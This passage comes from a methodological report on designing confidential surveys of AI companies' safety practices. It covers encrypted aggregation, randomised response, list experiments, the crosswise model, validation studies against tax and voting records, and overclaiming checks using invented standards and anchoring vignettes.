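SCRAM works mainly with sums, so it records categories as zeros and ones. A company that has fully implemented a control enters 1 in the "fully implemented" cell and 0 in the cells for the other levels. The totals show how many companies are at each level.

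In the first trial, seven large companies contributed data on 50 security incidents, according to MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments*. A later paper by the SCRAM researchers puts the number of companies at six. Help Net Security reports that many other companies were interested but wanted to see the first results before contributing.

Every company in the trial said that it blocked access to unauthorised ports, the network openings that outsiders should not be able to use. Yet attacks through such ports were among the three most expensive types of failure, each of which cost the companies more than $1 million in total. Some companies may have overstated their controls, or blocked most of the ports but not all. The researchers interpreted the result as showing that losses can occur even where defences are well developed. Encrypting answers doesn't make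 them true, but pooling the companies' claims and losses exposed the inconsistency, and an AI survey could do the same with safety controls and incidents.

Secrecy also gave the companies only limited protection, because once the researchers announced that every company had said yes, anyone who knew that a particular company had taken part knew its answer.

### What the totals give away

A later round, reported in *Mind the Gap* by Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues, leaked more detail. In it, 25 large American companies from one industry group rated their implementation of 22 security controls on a four-level scale and reported their losses from incidents between January 2021 and June 2023. The average implementation rating was 78%. The researchers withheld the group's name because readers could use its membership list to narrow down which companies took part.

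Only three of the 25 companies reported losses, totalling $580,000. The released totals showed that two had lost between $50,000 and $500,000 each, and the third between $5,000 and $50,000. The two larger losses therefore add up to at least $530,000, so the larger of them must be between $265,000 and $500,000. The company with the other large loss can use its own figure to narrow this range. If it lost $100,000, it knows that the largest loss was between $430,000 and $475,000. Reynolds and colleagues used similar subtractions and settled on $450,000 for their model.

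In his 2024 master's thesis, *Advancing SCRAM*, Magrefty set up this kind of deduction as a mathematical problem and showed that SCRAM's totals can reveal sensitive information about individual participants. One of his remedies is to group similar values and publish only a summary of each group. Another is to add randomness to the answers themselves, which the next section covers.

The standard remedy, differential privacy, adds random noise to the published results so that no single participant changes them much. It works poorly for small groups. At a common setting, the noise in a count has a standard deviation of about 1.4 companies, which is 0.14 percentage points in a survey of 1,000 companies but 5.7 points in a group of 25. Protecting dozens of counts at once requires more noise. *Beyond Cryptography* (Pence, 2022) developed an alternative for SCRAM's counts because the platform has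 few contributors and its users can't tolerate much noise.

SCRAM's secrecy also prevents ordinary data cleaning. *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* reports that one company formatted its data wrongly in the first trial. Reynolds and colleagues used an automatic check before each upload, but they still couldn't inspect individual answers. If 25 companies all score 78 but one enters 0.78, the average falls to 74.9, which looks plausible. Software on each company's own computer should therefore reject impossible or suspicious values before encrypting them.

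It is unclear whether encryption makes respondents more candid. *Municipal cyber risk modeling using cryptographic computing to inform cyber policymaking* (Baral, Reynolds and colleagues) used a secure platform, SCRAM, to collect data from 83 municipalities. Weitzner's slides on the project give an average self-rated maturity of only 21 out of 100 for incident response, so the municipalities were willing to admit weaknesses. But the slides also report that adoption of multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, was 72% in the SCRAM data and 24% in an insurance survey of 215 respondents. Weitzner warns that the two surveys used different methods and are not directly comparable, but the comparison gives no support to the idea that encrypted collection leads to more modest claims. A fair test would randomly assign organisations to encrypted or ordinary collection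 and check a sample from each group against records.

### A protocol for an AI safety survey

Confidentiality is a better default than complete anonymity for most surveys of AI safety maturity, because factual questions need careful answers and follow-up, and a company's other answers may identify it anyway. Encrypted collection is worth the trouble when companies would otherwise refuse to take part and the researchers need only totals. Neither approach can hide the answers of a handful of well-known AI developers.

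1. List everyone who might see an answer, and what each of them could do with it.
2. Collect only the detail that the analysis needs, such as region instead of country, and keep free-text boxes to a minimum.
3. Have an independent firm hold the list of names and codes, without access to the answers.
4. Put the most sensitive questions, such as those about failed tests, in a short anonymous questionnaire with its own one-time tokens and no company details.
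5. Set a date for deleting the list of names. If the survey includes an audit or will return to the same companies, get their consent at the start and keep the list until that work is finished.
6. Before publishing, check every table for groups of fewer than ten companies, for results that readers can work out by subtraction, and for unanimous answers.
7. Publish tables and keep the microdata on a secure computer.
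8. Pilot the confidentiality statement, and rewrite it if respondents misunderstand who will see their answers.

The statement should admit the limits of the promise, because a respondent who discovers them later has good reason to distrust the next survey. For the main questionnaire, it could read:

> An independent firm knows which companies are taking part but cannot see their answers, which go to the research team without company names. We will not give your answers to your employer or to the survey's sponsor, and we will publish results only for groups of at least ten companies. The firm will delete its list of names on 30 June 2027. A court could order the firm or the research team to disclose what it holds.

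## Questions that hide the individual answer

A court can order researchers to hand over their records even if they promised confidentiality. An indirect question adds randomness to each answer, so the records don't show what any respondent admitted and are far less useful to anyone looking for a culprit. Researchers can still estimate how common a failing is across the sample, because the effect of chance is predictable over a thousand answers, though not for any one of them.

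Few managers would want to endorse a statement such as "We released an AI system without completing our own safety review." The statement should cover a fixed period, such as the past 12 months. A company with no safety review can truthfully deny it, so the survey should ask directly whether the company has a review procedure, and put the sensitive statement only to companies that have one.

### Randomised response

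Stanley Warner proposed randomised response in 1965. Chance decides which of two opposite statements each informant responds to, and she answers "yes" or "no" without revealing which one it was:

- With probability *p*: "We released an AI system without completing our own safety review."
- With probability 1 − *p*: "We completed our own safety review of every AI system we released."

To make *p* equal 0.7, researchers can ask the informant to think of a friend's phone number. If the number ends in 0 to 6, she responds to the first statement, and otherwise to the second. A private number is better than a random draw on the screen because she may suspect the software of recording the draw.

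A company answers "yes" if it skipped a review and got the first statement, or if it skipped none and got the second. If π is the true prevalence of skipped reviews, then:

*yes share = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π) = (2p − 1)π + 1 − p*

Rearranging gives the estimate:

*π = (yes share + p − 1) / (2p − 1)*

With *p* = 0.7 and 46% answering "yes", the estimate is (0.46 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.4, or 40%.

The price is precision. With *n* respondents, the standard error is:

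*standard error = √(yes share × no share / n) / |2p − 1|*

For 1,000 respondents this comes to 3.9 points, against 1.5 for a direct question. Matching the direct question's precision would take about 6.5 times as many companies. A designer can buy some precision back by raising *p*, but a "yes" then becomes more incriminating:

| *p* | Share of "yes" answers that come from companies that skipped a review | Standard error with 1,000 respondents |
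|---|---|---|
| 1 (direct question) | 100% | 1.5 points |
| 0.9 | 86% | 2.0 points |
| 0.7 | 61% | 3.9 points |
| 0.6 | 50% | 7.9 points |

The table assumes a true prevalence of 40% and honest answers. At *p* = 0.5, half the sample answers "yes" whatever the true prevalence is, so the survey can't estimate it.

Many surveys use a simpler version with a coin. Informants who toss heads say "yes" regardless, and those who toss tails answer the sensitive question truthfully. As Bursztyn and colleagues explain, if 20 out of 100 people say "no", they must come from the 50 or so who tossed tails. The other 30 of those 50, or 60%, have therefore done the thing in question. But a "no" clears the company, so an informant with something to hide can say "no" whatever the coin shows.

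### The list experiment

In a list experiment, researchers randomly split the sample in two. One group sees a few ordinary statements and the other sees the same ones plus the sensitive statement. Informants report only how many statements are true of their company. Because the split is random, the ordinary statements should contribute equally to both groups' averages, so:

*prevalence = mean count with the sensitive statement − mean count without it*

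If the mean counts in a list experiment's two groups are 2.2 and 1.8, the estimate is 40%. With 500 companies in each group and a standard deviation of 1 in the counts, the standard error is √(1/500 + 1/500), or 6.3 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval is about 28% to 52%. This experiment needs almost 17 times the sample of a direct question for the same precision.

The choice of ordinary statements matters a great deal. An informant who finds that every statement applies gives herself away by reporting the full count. To prevent this, Rinken et al., in *Response Error in a List Experiment*, recommend four ordinary items: one that is widely true, one that is rarely true and two that exclude each other. An AI survey could use these:

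- We held a meeting for all staff last year.
- We changed our payroll supplier in the past three months.
- Our busiest month last year fell between January and June.
- Our busiest month last year fell between July and December.

Suppose 75% of companies held the meeting and 5% changed supplier. The average count is still 1.8, but the counts vary less, so the standard error falls from 6.3 points to 3.8. The lower variation also makes individual answers easier to infer, because most companies now have an ordinary count of exactly 2. If 40% skipped a review, about 93% of the companies that report a 3 in the longer-list group skipped one.

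When companies are the respondents, the ordinary statements have to be private as well as dull. If they concern facts that outsiders can look up, such as the year the company was founded or where its head office is, anyone who knows which company answered can work out how many of them are true and subtract that from the company's total. Individuals mostly don't face this risk.

A double list experiment gives a more precise estimate from the same number of companies. Each company sees two different lists, one of which, chosen at random, includes the sensitive statement. If the counts on the two lists are unrelated, the standard error falls from 6.3 points to 4.5.

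### The crosswise model

The crosswise model, which dates from 2008, is a variant of randomised response that needs no coin. The informant considers two statements together:

- We released an AI system without completing our own safety review.
- My mother was born in January, February or March.

She answers "same" if both statements are true or both are false, and "different" if only one is true. The method's main advantage is that neither answer is an obvious denial. The estimate uses Warner's formula, but *p* is the known prevalence of the harmless statement, and the share answering "same" replaces the share answering yes. If *p* is 0.25 and 55% answer "same", the estimate is (0.55 + 0.25 − 1) / (−0.5), or 40%.

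The weakness appears when some informants tick a box at random. Suppose no company skipped a review. Every informant should then answer "same" unless her mother was born in those three months, so 75% should give that answer. If 10% answer at random, the share falls to 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 50%, or 72.5%, and the formula gives an estimated prevalence of 5%, even though the true figure is zero.

If a share *c* of respondents answer a direct yes-or-no question at random, the measured prevalence follows the same formula, (1 − *c*) × true prevalence + *c*/2. But *c* is likely to be larger when the instructions are strange.

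List experiments can go wrong in the same way. If careless informants pick a number at random from zero to the length of the list, their average is 2 on a list of four and 2.5 on a list of five. When 10% of informants do this, they also add 5 percentage points of false prevalence. If they instead pick a plausible number without noticing the list's length, they pull the estimate towards zero.

### The evidence from higher admissions

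People usually admit to more when the question hides their answer. Bursztyn and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which randomised response raised the reported prevalence of stigmatised behaviour by 11 percentage points on average. They also tabulate a study of people who had all committed social security fraud. In that study, 25% admitted it face to face and 19% on a computer, while two versions of randomised response produced estimates of 43% and 49%. The technique made little difference among people with criminal convictions, 58% of whom admitted a conviction when asked directly, compared with a randomised response estimate of 60%.

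Kundt, Misch and Nerré tested the crosswise model on companies. Their paper, *Re-Assessing the Merits of Measuring Tax Evasions through Surveys*, reports on face-to-face interviews in late 2012 with 422 Serbian firms of up to 99 employees. They randomly assigned 206 firms to the crosswise model, using the last digit of a friend's phone number as the harmless fact. The other 216 got a form of the peer question, a forgivingly worded question about whether "firms like this" underreport. The crosswise model estimated that 33.9% of firms hid at least a tenth of their sales from the tax authority, compared with 23.9% by the peer question. For wages paid in undeclared cash, the estimates were 30.2% and 26.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

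Kundt and colleagues conclude that the crosswise model gives better information about tax evasion, but the sales result is less solid than it looks. Its p-value was 0.059, and about 23% of the firms that got the peer question declined to answer it. The researchers counted these firms as saying "no". Leaving them out raises the peer estimate to roughly 31% and shrinks the gap from 10 points to about 3. Interviewers pressed harder for answers in the crosswise group, where nobody refused. As a check, the researchers used a follow-up question that did not accept refusals. It produced a peer estimate of only 17%, which widens the gap, but it asked for a percentage range and so was not quite the same question.

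By the formula above, carelessness would explain the original 10 points if about 38% of the crosswise group answered at random. That seems like a lot, but Kundt and colleagues thought it unlikely that the respondents understood exactly how the method worked, and they had no tax records to check the answers against.

### A vote with a known result

*An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, by Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro, had an outside benchmark, the official results of a 2011 Mississippi vote on an amendment declaring that life begins at conception. Opposing the amendment was socially awkward there. A poll the day before the vote put opposition at 44%, but the amendment failed with 57.6% against. The researchers later telephoned 2,655 people who had voted, in 19 counties chosen because opposition had been unexpectedly high. The official "no"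 vote in those counties was 65.3%.

Among people who gave a direct answer, about 40% said they had voted "no". The raw averages imply about 44% for the list experiment and about 63% for randomised response. The 63% estimate is probably the best single result in favour of randomised response. With randomised response, 13% of people left the question unanswered, all of them by refusing. With the direct question, 19% gave no answer, but only about 2% refused and the other 17% said they didn't know. In the list experiment, under 3% gave no answer.

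The result has a flaw that matters for an AI survey. Before the main question, respondents practised the coin method on whether they had voted at all. Everyone in the sample had voted, so everyone should have said "yes". Only about 90% of those who answered did, which the coin formula converts to an estimated turnout of 80% instead of 100%. Apparently some people were confused, or said "no" because it felt safe. If the same share wrongly said "no" to the main question, correcting for it would cut the estimated "no" vote from 63% to roughly 50%. The close match with the official result would then be partly luck.

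Rosenfeld and colleagues considered this possibility. Counties with more wrong answers to the practice question did not have higher estimates on the main question, which is evidence against this explanation, and the practice round may have cleared up some of the confusion. Still, a mistaken "no" counted towards the awkward answer in Mississippi, whereas it would count towards the flattering one in a survey about skipped safety reviews. If 40% of companies had skipped a review, and a tenth of those that should say "yes" under the coin method said "no", the estimate would be 26%.

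Because ballots are secret, the Mississippi study could compare only totals. It couldn't show whether the people the method counted as "no" voters were the ones who had voted "no".

### Ugandan firms and their tax records

The study closest to an AI maturity survey asked firms about their own legal compliance and checked the answers firm by firm. *Lies in disguise* (Markhof, Dietrich and Vincent, 2025) surveyed small and medium-sized businesses in Kampala, 1,460 in late 2023 and 1,923 a year later. In 87% of cases, the respondent was the person who knew most about the firm's taxes. Interviewers confirmed that they had the right firm and read out a standard explanation of the tax rules to reduce wrong answers caused by ignorance.

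The benchmark came from two sets of official records. Firms in Kampala must file a business tax return with the national authority and buy a yearly trade licence from the city. A firm missing from one set of records may have closed, but if it appears in the other, it was still trading. Dietrich, Markhof and Vincent (2026), in *The cost of bureaucratic fragmentation*, linked the two sets for 155,000 firms. On average, 43% of firms verifiably active in a given year between 2018 and 2023 had not filed the national tax return, and 49% had not paid for a licence. Only 14% met both requirements.

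The study's registration, *Validating measurement approaches for sensitive topics with administrative tax data in Uganda* (Dietrich, Markhof and Vincent, 2023), describes three experiments with about 1,500 firms in the first survey. In the list experiment and in randomised response, half the firms would answer about the national tax and half about the licence. In the third, half would get a direct question and half a question with a reward designed to encourage truthful answers. Bursztyn and colleagues tabulate results from 1,571 direct answers, 1,459 answers from the list experiment, 1,460 from randomised response and 1,320 with the reward.

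Tax evasion is a failing, not a desirable practice, so overstatement here produces false negatives. The false negative rate is the share of evaders that the survey counts as compliant, and the false positive rate is the share of compliant firms that it counts as evaders.

A list experiment hides each firm's answer, so Markhof and colleagues calculated the false positive and false negative rates from group estimates. They used tax records to split the sample into compliant firms and evaders, then estimated the prevalence of evasion in each group. Among compliant firms it should be zero, so any positive estimate is the false positive rate. Among evaders it should be 100%, so the shortfall is the false negative rate.

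| Method | Estimated evasion (true figure 43%) | False negative rate | False positive rate | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 9% | 85% | 5% | 60% |
| List experiment | 20% | 75% | 16% | 59% |
| Randomised response | 30% | 65% | 27% | 57% |

(Bursztyn and colleagues give 18% as the list experiment's false positive rate in their main text and 16% in their appendix. The appendix figure fits the other results better.)

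The direct question missed 85% of evaders, and adding the reward barely changed the estimate, which was 10%. Randomised response came closest to the true rate of 43%, but more than half of the extra admissions it produced were false. Among 1,000 such firms, of which 430 evade tax, the direct question counts 93 as evaders, 65 rightly and 28 wrongly. Randomised response counts 304, of which about 150 are evaders and 154 are compliant. Around 125 of the 211 extra admissions are therefore false. The proportion is about the same for the list experiment, where some 63 of the 106 extra admissions are false.

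None of the methods was much better than no survey. An analyst who assumed every firm complied would have been right for 57% of them.

### Why a closer total can mislead

The Ugandan error rates also show what would happen if evasion were rarer. Any of these methods will produce:

*estimate = true prevalence × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − true prevalence) × false positive rate*

If only 5% of firms evaded tax and the error rates stayed the same, the direct question would give an estimate of about 6%, the list experiment 16% and randomised response 27%. The direct question would then be the most accurate method instead of the least accurate.

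Worse, the estimates barely change when the true rate does. If evasion fell from 43% to 5%, the randomised response estimate would drop by only 3 points, from 30% to 27%, and the direct estimate by about 4. A survey with errors like these could show almost no progress over years in which companies almost entirely stopped skipping safety reviews. The real error rates might change as the behaviour became rarer, but nobody would know by how much without a benchmark.

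This is a problem for most research on indirect questions, which makes the "more is better" assumption that the method producing the most admissions of bad behaviour is the most accurate. Wolter and Diekmann, in *False Positives and the “More-Is-Better” Assumption in Sensitive Question Research*, point out that the techniques can also produce more admissions by counting innocent respondents as guilty. *Pouring water into wine* makes the same objection to the crosswise model, whose higher estimates could come from confused respondents ticking answers at random.

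Hoeglinger and Diekmann (2017), in *Uncovering a blind spot in sensitive question research*, tested directly for false positives and found that the most widely used version of the crosswise model produced a non-negligible number of them. They also found that several earlier validation studies had missed this defect because they did not test for it. A study in which every respondent is guilty, like the one on social security fraud, can't detect false positives.

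Later experiments with dice games, in which researchers could tell who had cheated, show that this problem is serious when few people are guilty. In one game, about 6% of players cheated, but one version of randomised response gave an estimate of 14%. It counted 12% of honest players as cheats, so nearly four in five of those it counted as cheats were honest. In a separate group where 4% had cheated, asking directly gave an estimate of 4%.

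Errors can also cancel out. In a British study of turnout that Bursztyn and colleagues include, 13% of the sample had not voted. The list experiment's estimate of 14% was closer than the direct question's 10%, but only because it counted more voters as non-voters. It identified 57% of the actual non-voters, while the direct question identified 73%.

Hiding the individual answer may still make people more candid. In Uganda, randomised response detected 35% of evaders, compared with 15% for the direct question. Some of that rise may come from confusion, since a confused evader will sometimes give the incriminating answer by accident. But the fraud study is hard to explain by confusion alone, and so is an earlier study of plagiarism that Kundt and colleagues describe. In the plagiarism study, the crosswise model raised the estimate for partial plagiarism from 7.3% to 22.3%, but the estimate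 for severe plagiarism only rose from 1.0% to 1.6%. If many students had ticked boxes at random, the estimate for severe plagiarism should have risen much more. However, these two studies didn't count false positives, and the studies that do are mostly discouraging, so relying on these two alone would be too generous to the method.

### Confusion and distrust

In their second survey, Markhof and colleagues looked for the sources of error. Slightly more complex questions led to many more mistakes. Asking about compliance instead of non-compliance changed how people responded, and some interviewers were more diligent than others. The usual internal checks on list experiments did not reliably catch the problems. Krause and Wahl (2022), in *Non-Compliance with Indirect Questioning Techniques*, note that validation studies generally find more failure to follow instructions than "more is better"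 comparisons suggest.

The sensitive statement about safety reviews already contains a negative, "released without completing". Its opposite in Warner's method should therefore be "we completed our own safety review of every AI system we released". The alternative, "we did not release an AI system without completing our own safety review", is a double negative that an informant in a hurry will get wrong.

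Other respondents understand the method but don't trust it. Bursztyn and colleagues cite an experiment in which more than 79% of people said they had completely understood the instructions for randomised response, but fewer than 23% trusted it to protect their anonymity. The procedure can also arouse suspicion, as an elaborate assurance of confidentiality can. In one study, 23% of participants had lied about where they were. The direct question gave an estimate of 19%, and randomised response gave −26%. The estimate can be negative when people say "no" after the coin tells them to say "yes".

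AI companies' informants are probably better at following written instructions than the average shopkeeper in Kampala. But they are also busier, and a company lawyer who reviews the questionnaire may strike out any answer that looks like an admission, even if a coin toss could have produced it. Nobody has yet published a test of these methods on AI safety practices against an outside benchmark, so a survey designer can't assume that error rates would be lower than in Uganda.

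Like anonymity, an indirect question also does nothing to correct honest ignorance or self-deception.

### Using an indirect question in an AI survey

An indirect question is worth considering when the failing is probably common, respondents have good reason to fear the consequences of admitting it, and the sample is large. Sample size matters because a precise but biased estimate can be more accurate than an unbiased but imprecise one, as *Improving studies of sensitive topics using prior evidence* (2026) notes about list experiments. Suppose 40% of companies skipped a review but only 30% admit it when asked directly, a bias of 10 points. A list experiment whose answers have a standard deviation of 1 has a smaller typical error only above about 380 companies. If the bias is 5 points, the threshold is around 1,500. Both figures assume that the list removes all the bias and adds no false positives,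 so the real thresholds are higher.

A random part of the sample should get the direct question instead, because without it the designer can't tell whether the indirect question changed anything. Alternatively, everyone can answer both. *Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence* (2013) sets out how to combine them. The method takes direct admissions at face value and uses the list only to estimate how many of the remaining companies are hiding something:

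*prevalence = share who admit directly + share who deny × list estimate among those who deny*

If 15% admit directly and the list estimate among the other 85% is 29.4%, the combined prevalence is 40%. With 1,000 companies, the standard error falls from 6.3 points to about 5.9, a modest gain that grows as more companies admit directly. Combining the two questions also makes it possible to test the list. Among companies that admit the failing, adding the sensitive statement should raise the average count by exactly 1, and if it raises it by 0.7, something is wrong with the list. The list should come before the direct question, because Rosenfeld and colleagues found in a pilot that people refused indirect questions more often after the direct one. A company that admits the failing directly gives up its protection, so this design suits surveys where some respondents are willing to admit it.

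The survey can measure confusion by adding a second crosswise question about something that is false of every company in the sample, such as having been founded before the year 1500. The estimate should be zero. If it is 5%, about 10% of informants probably answered at random, and the designer can correct the main result:

*corrected prevalence = (estimate − c/2) / (1 − c)*

If *c* is 10%, an estimate of 8% for skipped reviews falls to 3.3%. This correction works only if people are equally careless about both questions, and it doesn't account for people who understood the instructions and lied.

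Even after these precautions, reporting a single method's margin of error would be misleading. In the Ugandan surveys, the differences between methods were about ten times as large as the standard errors within each one. Markhof and colleagues propose a statistical model that combines several methods and widens the uncertainty to reflect their disagreement. This is an improvement, but the four estimates from the first survey ranged from 9% to 30%, and the true figure was 43%. Records are therefore still needed, even when the methods agree or the reported range covers all their estimates.

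### Why one company cannot get a score

Applying Warner's formula to a single company shows why these methods can't produce individual maturity scores. With *p* = 0.7, a company that answers "yes" has an estimated prevalence of (1 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.4, or 175%, and one that answers "no" gets −75%. These numbers are meaningless for any one company, but their average over many companies approaches the true prevalence.

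An analyst can only estimate how likely it is that a particular company skipped a review. If 40% of all companies skipped one, the probability is 61% for a company that answered "yes" and 22% for one that answered "no". Marking down every company that said "yes" would wrongly penalise 39% of them, purely because of the digits in somebody's phone number. It would also break the promise that persuaded companies to answer.

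Asking the same company repeatedly would reveal more. After a second "yes" with a fresh phone number, the probability rises from 61% to 78%, and after enough rounds the analyst would be nearly certain. But a court or a competitor with the same file could work out as much as the analyst. The uncertainty about each company's answer is what protects it, so no refinement of the method can remove that uncertainty without removing the protection. Asking a company about many related sensitive statements also reveals more about it, because a company that skipped one kind of check has often skipped others.

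Warner's method is also imprecise for small groups. For 25 companies, its standard error is 25 points. Even between two regions with 500 companies each, a difference has to exceed about 15 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Each question also estimates only the share of companies for which the answer is yes, whereas a maturity model needs to place each company on one of several levels. An investor choosing between two AI suppliers therefore learns nothing about either from an indirect question, but a government might learn roughly how many companies skip their own safety reviews.

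## Detecting respondents who overclaim

An investor comparing two AI suppliers needs to judge each supplier's answers separately. Researchers have four tools that work on individual respondents without an audit: questionnaires about the respondent's own virtues, lists that contain invented items, fictional cases that show how strictly someone uses a rating scale, and payments for honest answers. The main tests of these tools involved students, academics and members of the public answering for themselves, so applying the results to people who answer for a company requires some inference.

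### Social desirability scales

The 1960 Marlowe-Crowne Social Desirability Scale has 33 true-or-false statements about behaviour that most people approve of but few always live up to. Someone who claims perfect behaviour is probably not being candid, so researchers read a high score as a sign that the respondent wants approval.

The Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding has 40 statements. Half measure self-deception, such as overconfidence in one's own memory, and half measure impression management. Respondents rate each statement from 1 (not true) to 7 (very true). Only extreme answers earn a point, because they are more likely to be distorted. Each half gives a score from 0 to 20.

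To use such a scale as a statistical control, researchers estimate how much reported maturity rises with the informant's scale score, then remove that part:

*adjusted maturity = reported maturity − b × (informant's scale score − average scale score)*

Here *b* is the number of maturity points associated with each additional point on the scale. Suppose *b* is 2 and the average scale score is 8. The correction lowers a company's reported maturity from 80 to 70 if its informant scores 13, and raises another company's from 60 to 70 if its informant scores 3.

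The adjustment does not change the sample's average, because the additions and subtractions cancel out. If every informant overstates by 10 points, the adjusted average is still 10 points too high.

The adjustment can also remove real differences. Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003), in *The Over-Claiming Technique*, ask how anyone could know whether a person who denies ever swearing is being honest, since some people really don't swear. People with high scores on these scales also tend to be more agreeable and conscientious. A conscientious governance lead may describe herself truthfully, and her company may have better controls because she runs them. If half of the 2 points in the example reflects better controls, the adjustment takes 5 points of real maturity away from the first company. Crowne came to regard the trait these scales measure as a part of a person's character that researchers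 can't remove, and he warned that dropping people with high scores would bias the sample. Bursztyn and colleagues raise a similar problem with using the scales in experiments, since the traits they measure may correlate with real differences in people's preferences.

A more basic objection to using the scales in a maturity survey is that they measure the informant, not the organisation. Suppose the second company's informant leaves, and a colleague with a scale score of 13 gives the same answers about the company. Its adjusted maturity falls from 70 to 50, although nothing about its AI systems has changed. Dozens of statements about personal virtue would also puzzle executives who had agreed to a survey about AI testing. A 16-statement version of the Balanced Inventory would annoy them less, but it has the same faults, so surveys should not use these scales to adjust a company's score.

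### Real and invented standards

The overclaiming technique developed by Paulhus and colleagues asks people about some things that don't exist, which nobody can truthfully claim to know. The questionnaire lists 150 names and terms, a fifth of them invented, from ten fields such as physical sciences and consumer products. Respondents rate their familiarity with each from 0 ("never heard of it") to 6 ("know it very well"). In a study of 137 students, respondents claimed at least slight familiarity with 44% of the real items and 25% of the invented ones.

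An AI survey could mix 20 real standards and laws, such as ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU's AI Act, with ten invented ones, such as a "Rotterdam Code for Model Assurance". Suppose an informant recognises 16 of the real ones (80%) and three of the invented ones (30%). Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics first applied to tasks such as spotting faint signals, separates what she knows from her readiness to say yes:

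1. Convert each percentage into a *z* value, the point on a standard bell curve that has that percentage of the curve below it. For 80% this is 0.842, and for 30% it is −0.524.
2. Subtract the second from the first to get the discrimination score: 0.842 − (−0.524) = 1.37. A score of zero would mean that she can't tell real standards from invented ones.
3. Average the two and reverse the sign to get the bias score: −(0.842 − 0.524) / 2 = −0.16. A negative score means that she leans towards claiming recognition.

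(Paulhus and colleagues leave out the sign reversal, so that a higher score means more overclaiming.)

Informants with similar knowledge can have very different bias scores:

| Real standards recognised | Invented standards recognised | Discrimination | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10% | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| 95% | 60% | 1.39 | −0.95 |

An analyst who counted only the real standards would think that the informant in the bottom row knew the most.

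The bias score could mislead a survey designer because it also depends on how many real standards an informant recognises. An informant who recognises 95% of the real standards and 30% of the invented ones gets a bias score of −0.56. She looks more prone to overclaiming than the informant in the middle row, although both claimed three invented standards and she knows more about the real ones. Researchers should therefore publish the share of invented items claimed alongside the bias score. Paulhus and colleagues preferred not to rely on that share alone, because it often rises with the number of real items that people recognise.

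Short lists of invented items are unreliable. Someone who would claim 30% of such items in the long run has a 34% chance of claiming none from a list of three, but a 3% chance from a list of ten. A respondent who claims none also has no usable *z* value, because the bell curve never reaches 0%. A common fix is to add half an item to the number claimed and one to the number listed, which turns 0 out of 10 into 4.5%.

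### What overclaiming reveals about a respondent

In the study of 137 students, those with more bias scored higher on narcissism and self-deception, but not on impression management. They also tended to rate their intelligence above their IQ test results. This would make the technique a useful complement to anonymity, which does little about self-deception.

It may pick up deliberate exaggeration as well. When Paulhus and colleagues asked 76 students to answer once honestly and once to make the best possible impression, overclaiming rose markedly in the second round, even though the students knew that some items did not exist. In a separate experiment with 239 students, a warning about invented items reduced overclaiming, but narcissistic students still overclaimed more than others. (They were also more likely to say that they had seen the warning, whether or not they had received one.)

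A later study of 704 adults, Ludeke and Makransky's *Does the Over-Claiming Questionnaire measure over-claiming?*, found minimal support for using overclaiming to measure how much people misrepresent themselves. The study compared people's descriptions of their own personality and ability with descriptions by people who knew them and with results on an ability test. Its sample was larger than any of the student groups and probably closer to the population that answers business surveys. Even in the original result, the association of 0.25 between overclaiming and inflated self-ratings of intelligence explains only about 6% of the variation. It would therefore be hard to justify marking down a company because its informant claimed to know the Rotterdam Code.

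Invented items are more promising when they describe practices instead of standards. A checklist of controls could include one that doesn't exist, such as "rotating parameter custody", and ask whether the company has implemented it. This measures false claims about the organisation's own practices, which are the subject of the survey. If 5% of companies claim the invented control, and companies without red teaming falsely claim red teaming at the same rate, then when 14% of companies report red teaming, the true figure is about (14 − 5) / 95, or 9.5%. Equal rates are a strong assumption, because companies may exaggerate a well-known practice more than an obscure one, and some of the 5% will have ticked the box by accident.

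The invented name must also be plausible without resembling anything real. An informant who knows the AI Risk Management Framework published by the US standards agency NIST might honestly tick a fictional "NIST AI Assurance Framework". New AI standards appear so often that the designer should search for each invented name again just before the survey opens. Piloting the list on specialists helps, because an item that several of them recognise is probably too close to something real. Online respondents can look names up, so a perfect score may show only that they did so. Telling respondents that some items are invented is more honest than hiding it, and it might make them more careful in the rest of the questionnaire, though that is a guess.

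### Fictional companies as a yardstick

Two informants who both rate their company's safety practices at 4 out of 5 may have different ideas of what a 4 is. King, Murray and colleagues developed anchoring vignettes to deal with this (*Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, 2004). Respondents rate themselves and then several fictional cases on the same scale.

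An AI survey could describe three firms with ten AI systems each:

- Firm 1 tests none of its systems before release and looks into problems when customers complain.
- Firm 2 tests the five systems that customers use and reviews their logs once a month.
- Firm 3 tests all ten systems, reviews their logs every day, and withdrew one last year after it failed a test.

The researcher then replaces each informant's rating of her own company with its position relative to the three firms. This gives seven categories: below Firm 1 (category 1), level with Firm 1 (2), between Firms 1 and 2 (3), level with Firm 2 (4), between Firms 2 and 3 (5), level with Firm 3 (6), and above Firm 3 (7).

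| | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 | Own company | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient informant | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Strict informant | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

The lenient informant rates her company the same as a firm that tests half its systems, while the strict informant rates hers above a firm that tests all of them. The original ratings did not show this difference.

With *J* fictional firms, the method gives 2*J* + 1 categories. Tied ratings of those firms can leave a company's category uncertain. If an informant rates three fictional firms 2, 4 and 4 and her own company 4, her company could belong in category 4, 5 or 6. The categories also show only order, so the step from 3 to 4 need not be the same size as the step from 6 to 7.

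For ratings out of 100, there is a finer version that needs only two fictional firms. Setting the weaker firm at 0 and the stronger at 1 gives:

*position = (own rating − weaker firm's rating) / (stronger firm's rating − weaker firm's rating)*

An informant who gives her company 70, the weaker firm 40 and the stronger firm 80 places her company at 0.75. One who gives the three 70, 20 and 60 places hers at 1.25. This formula assumes that people rate without random error. King and colleagues use a fuller statistical model that allows for such error.

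### Correcting a comparison between countries

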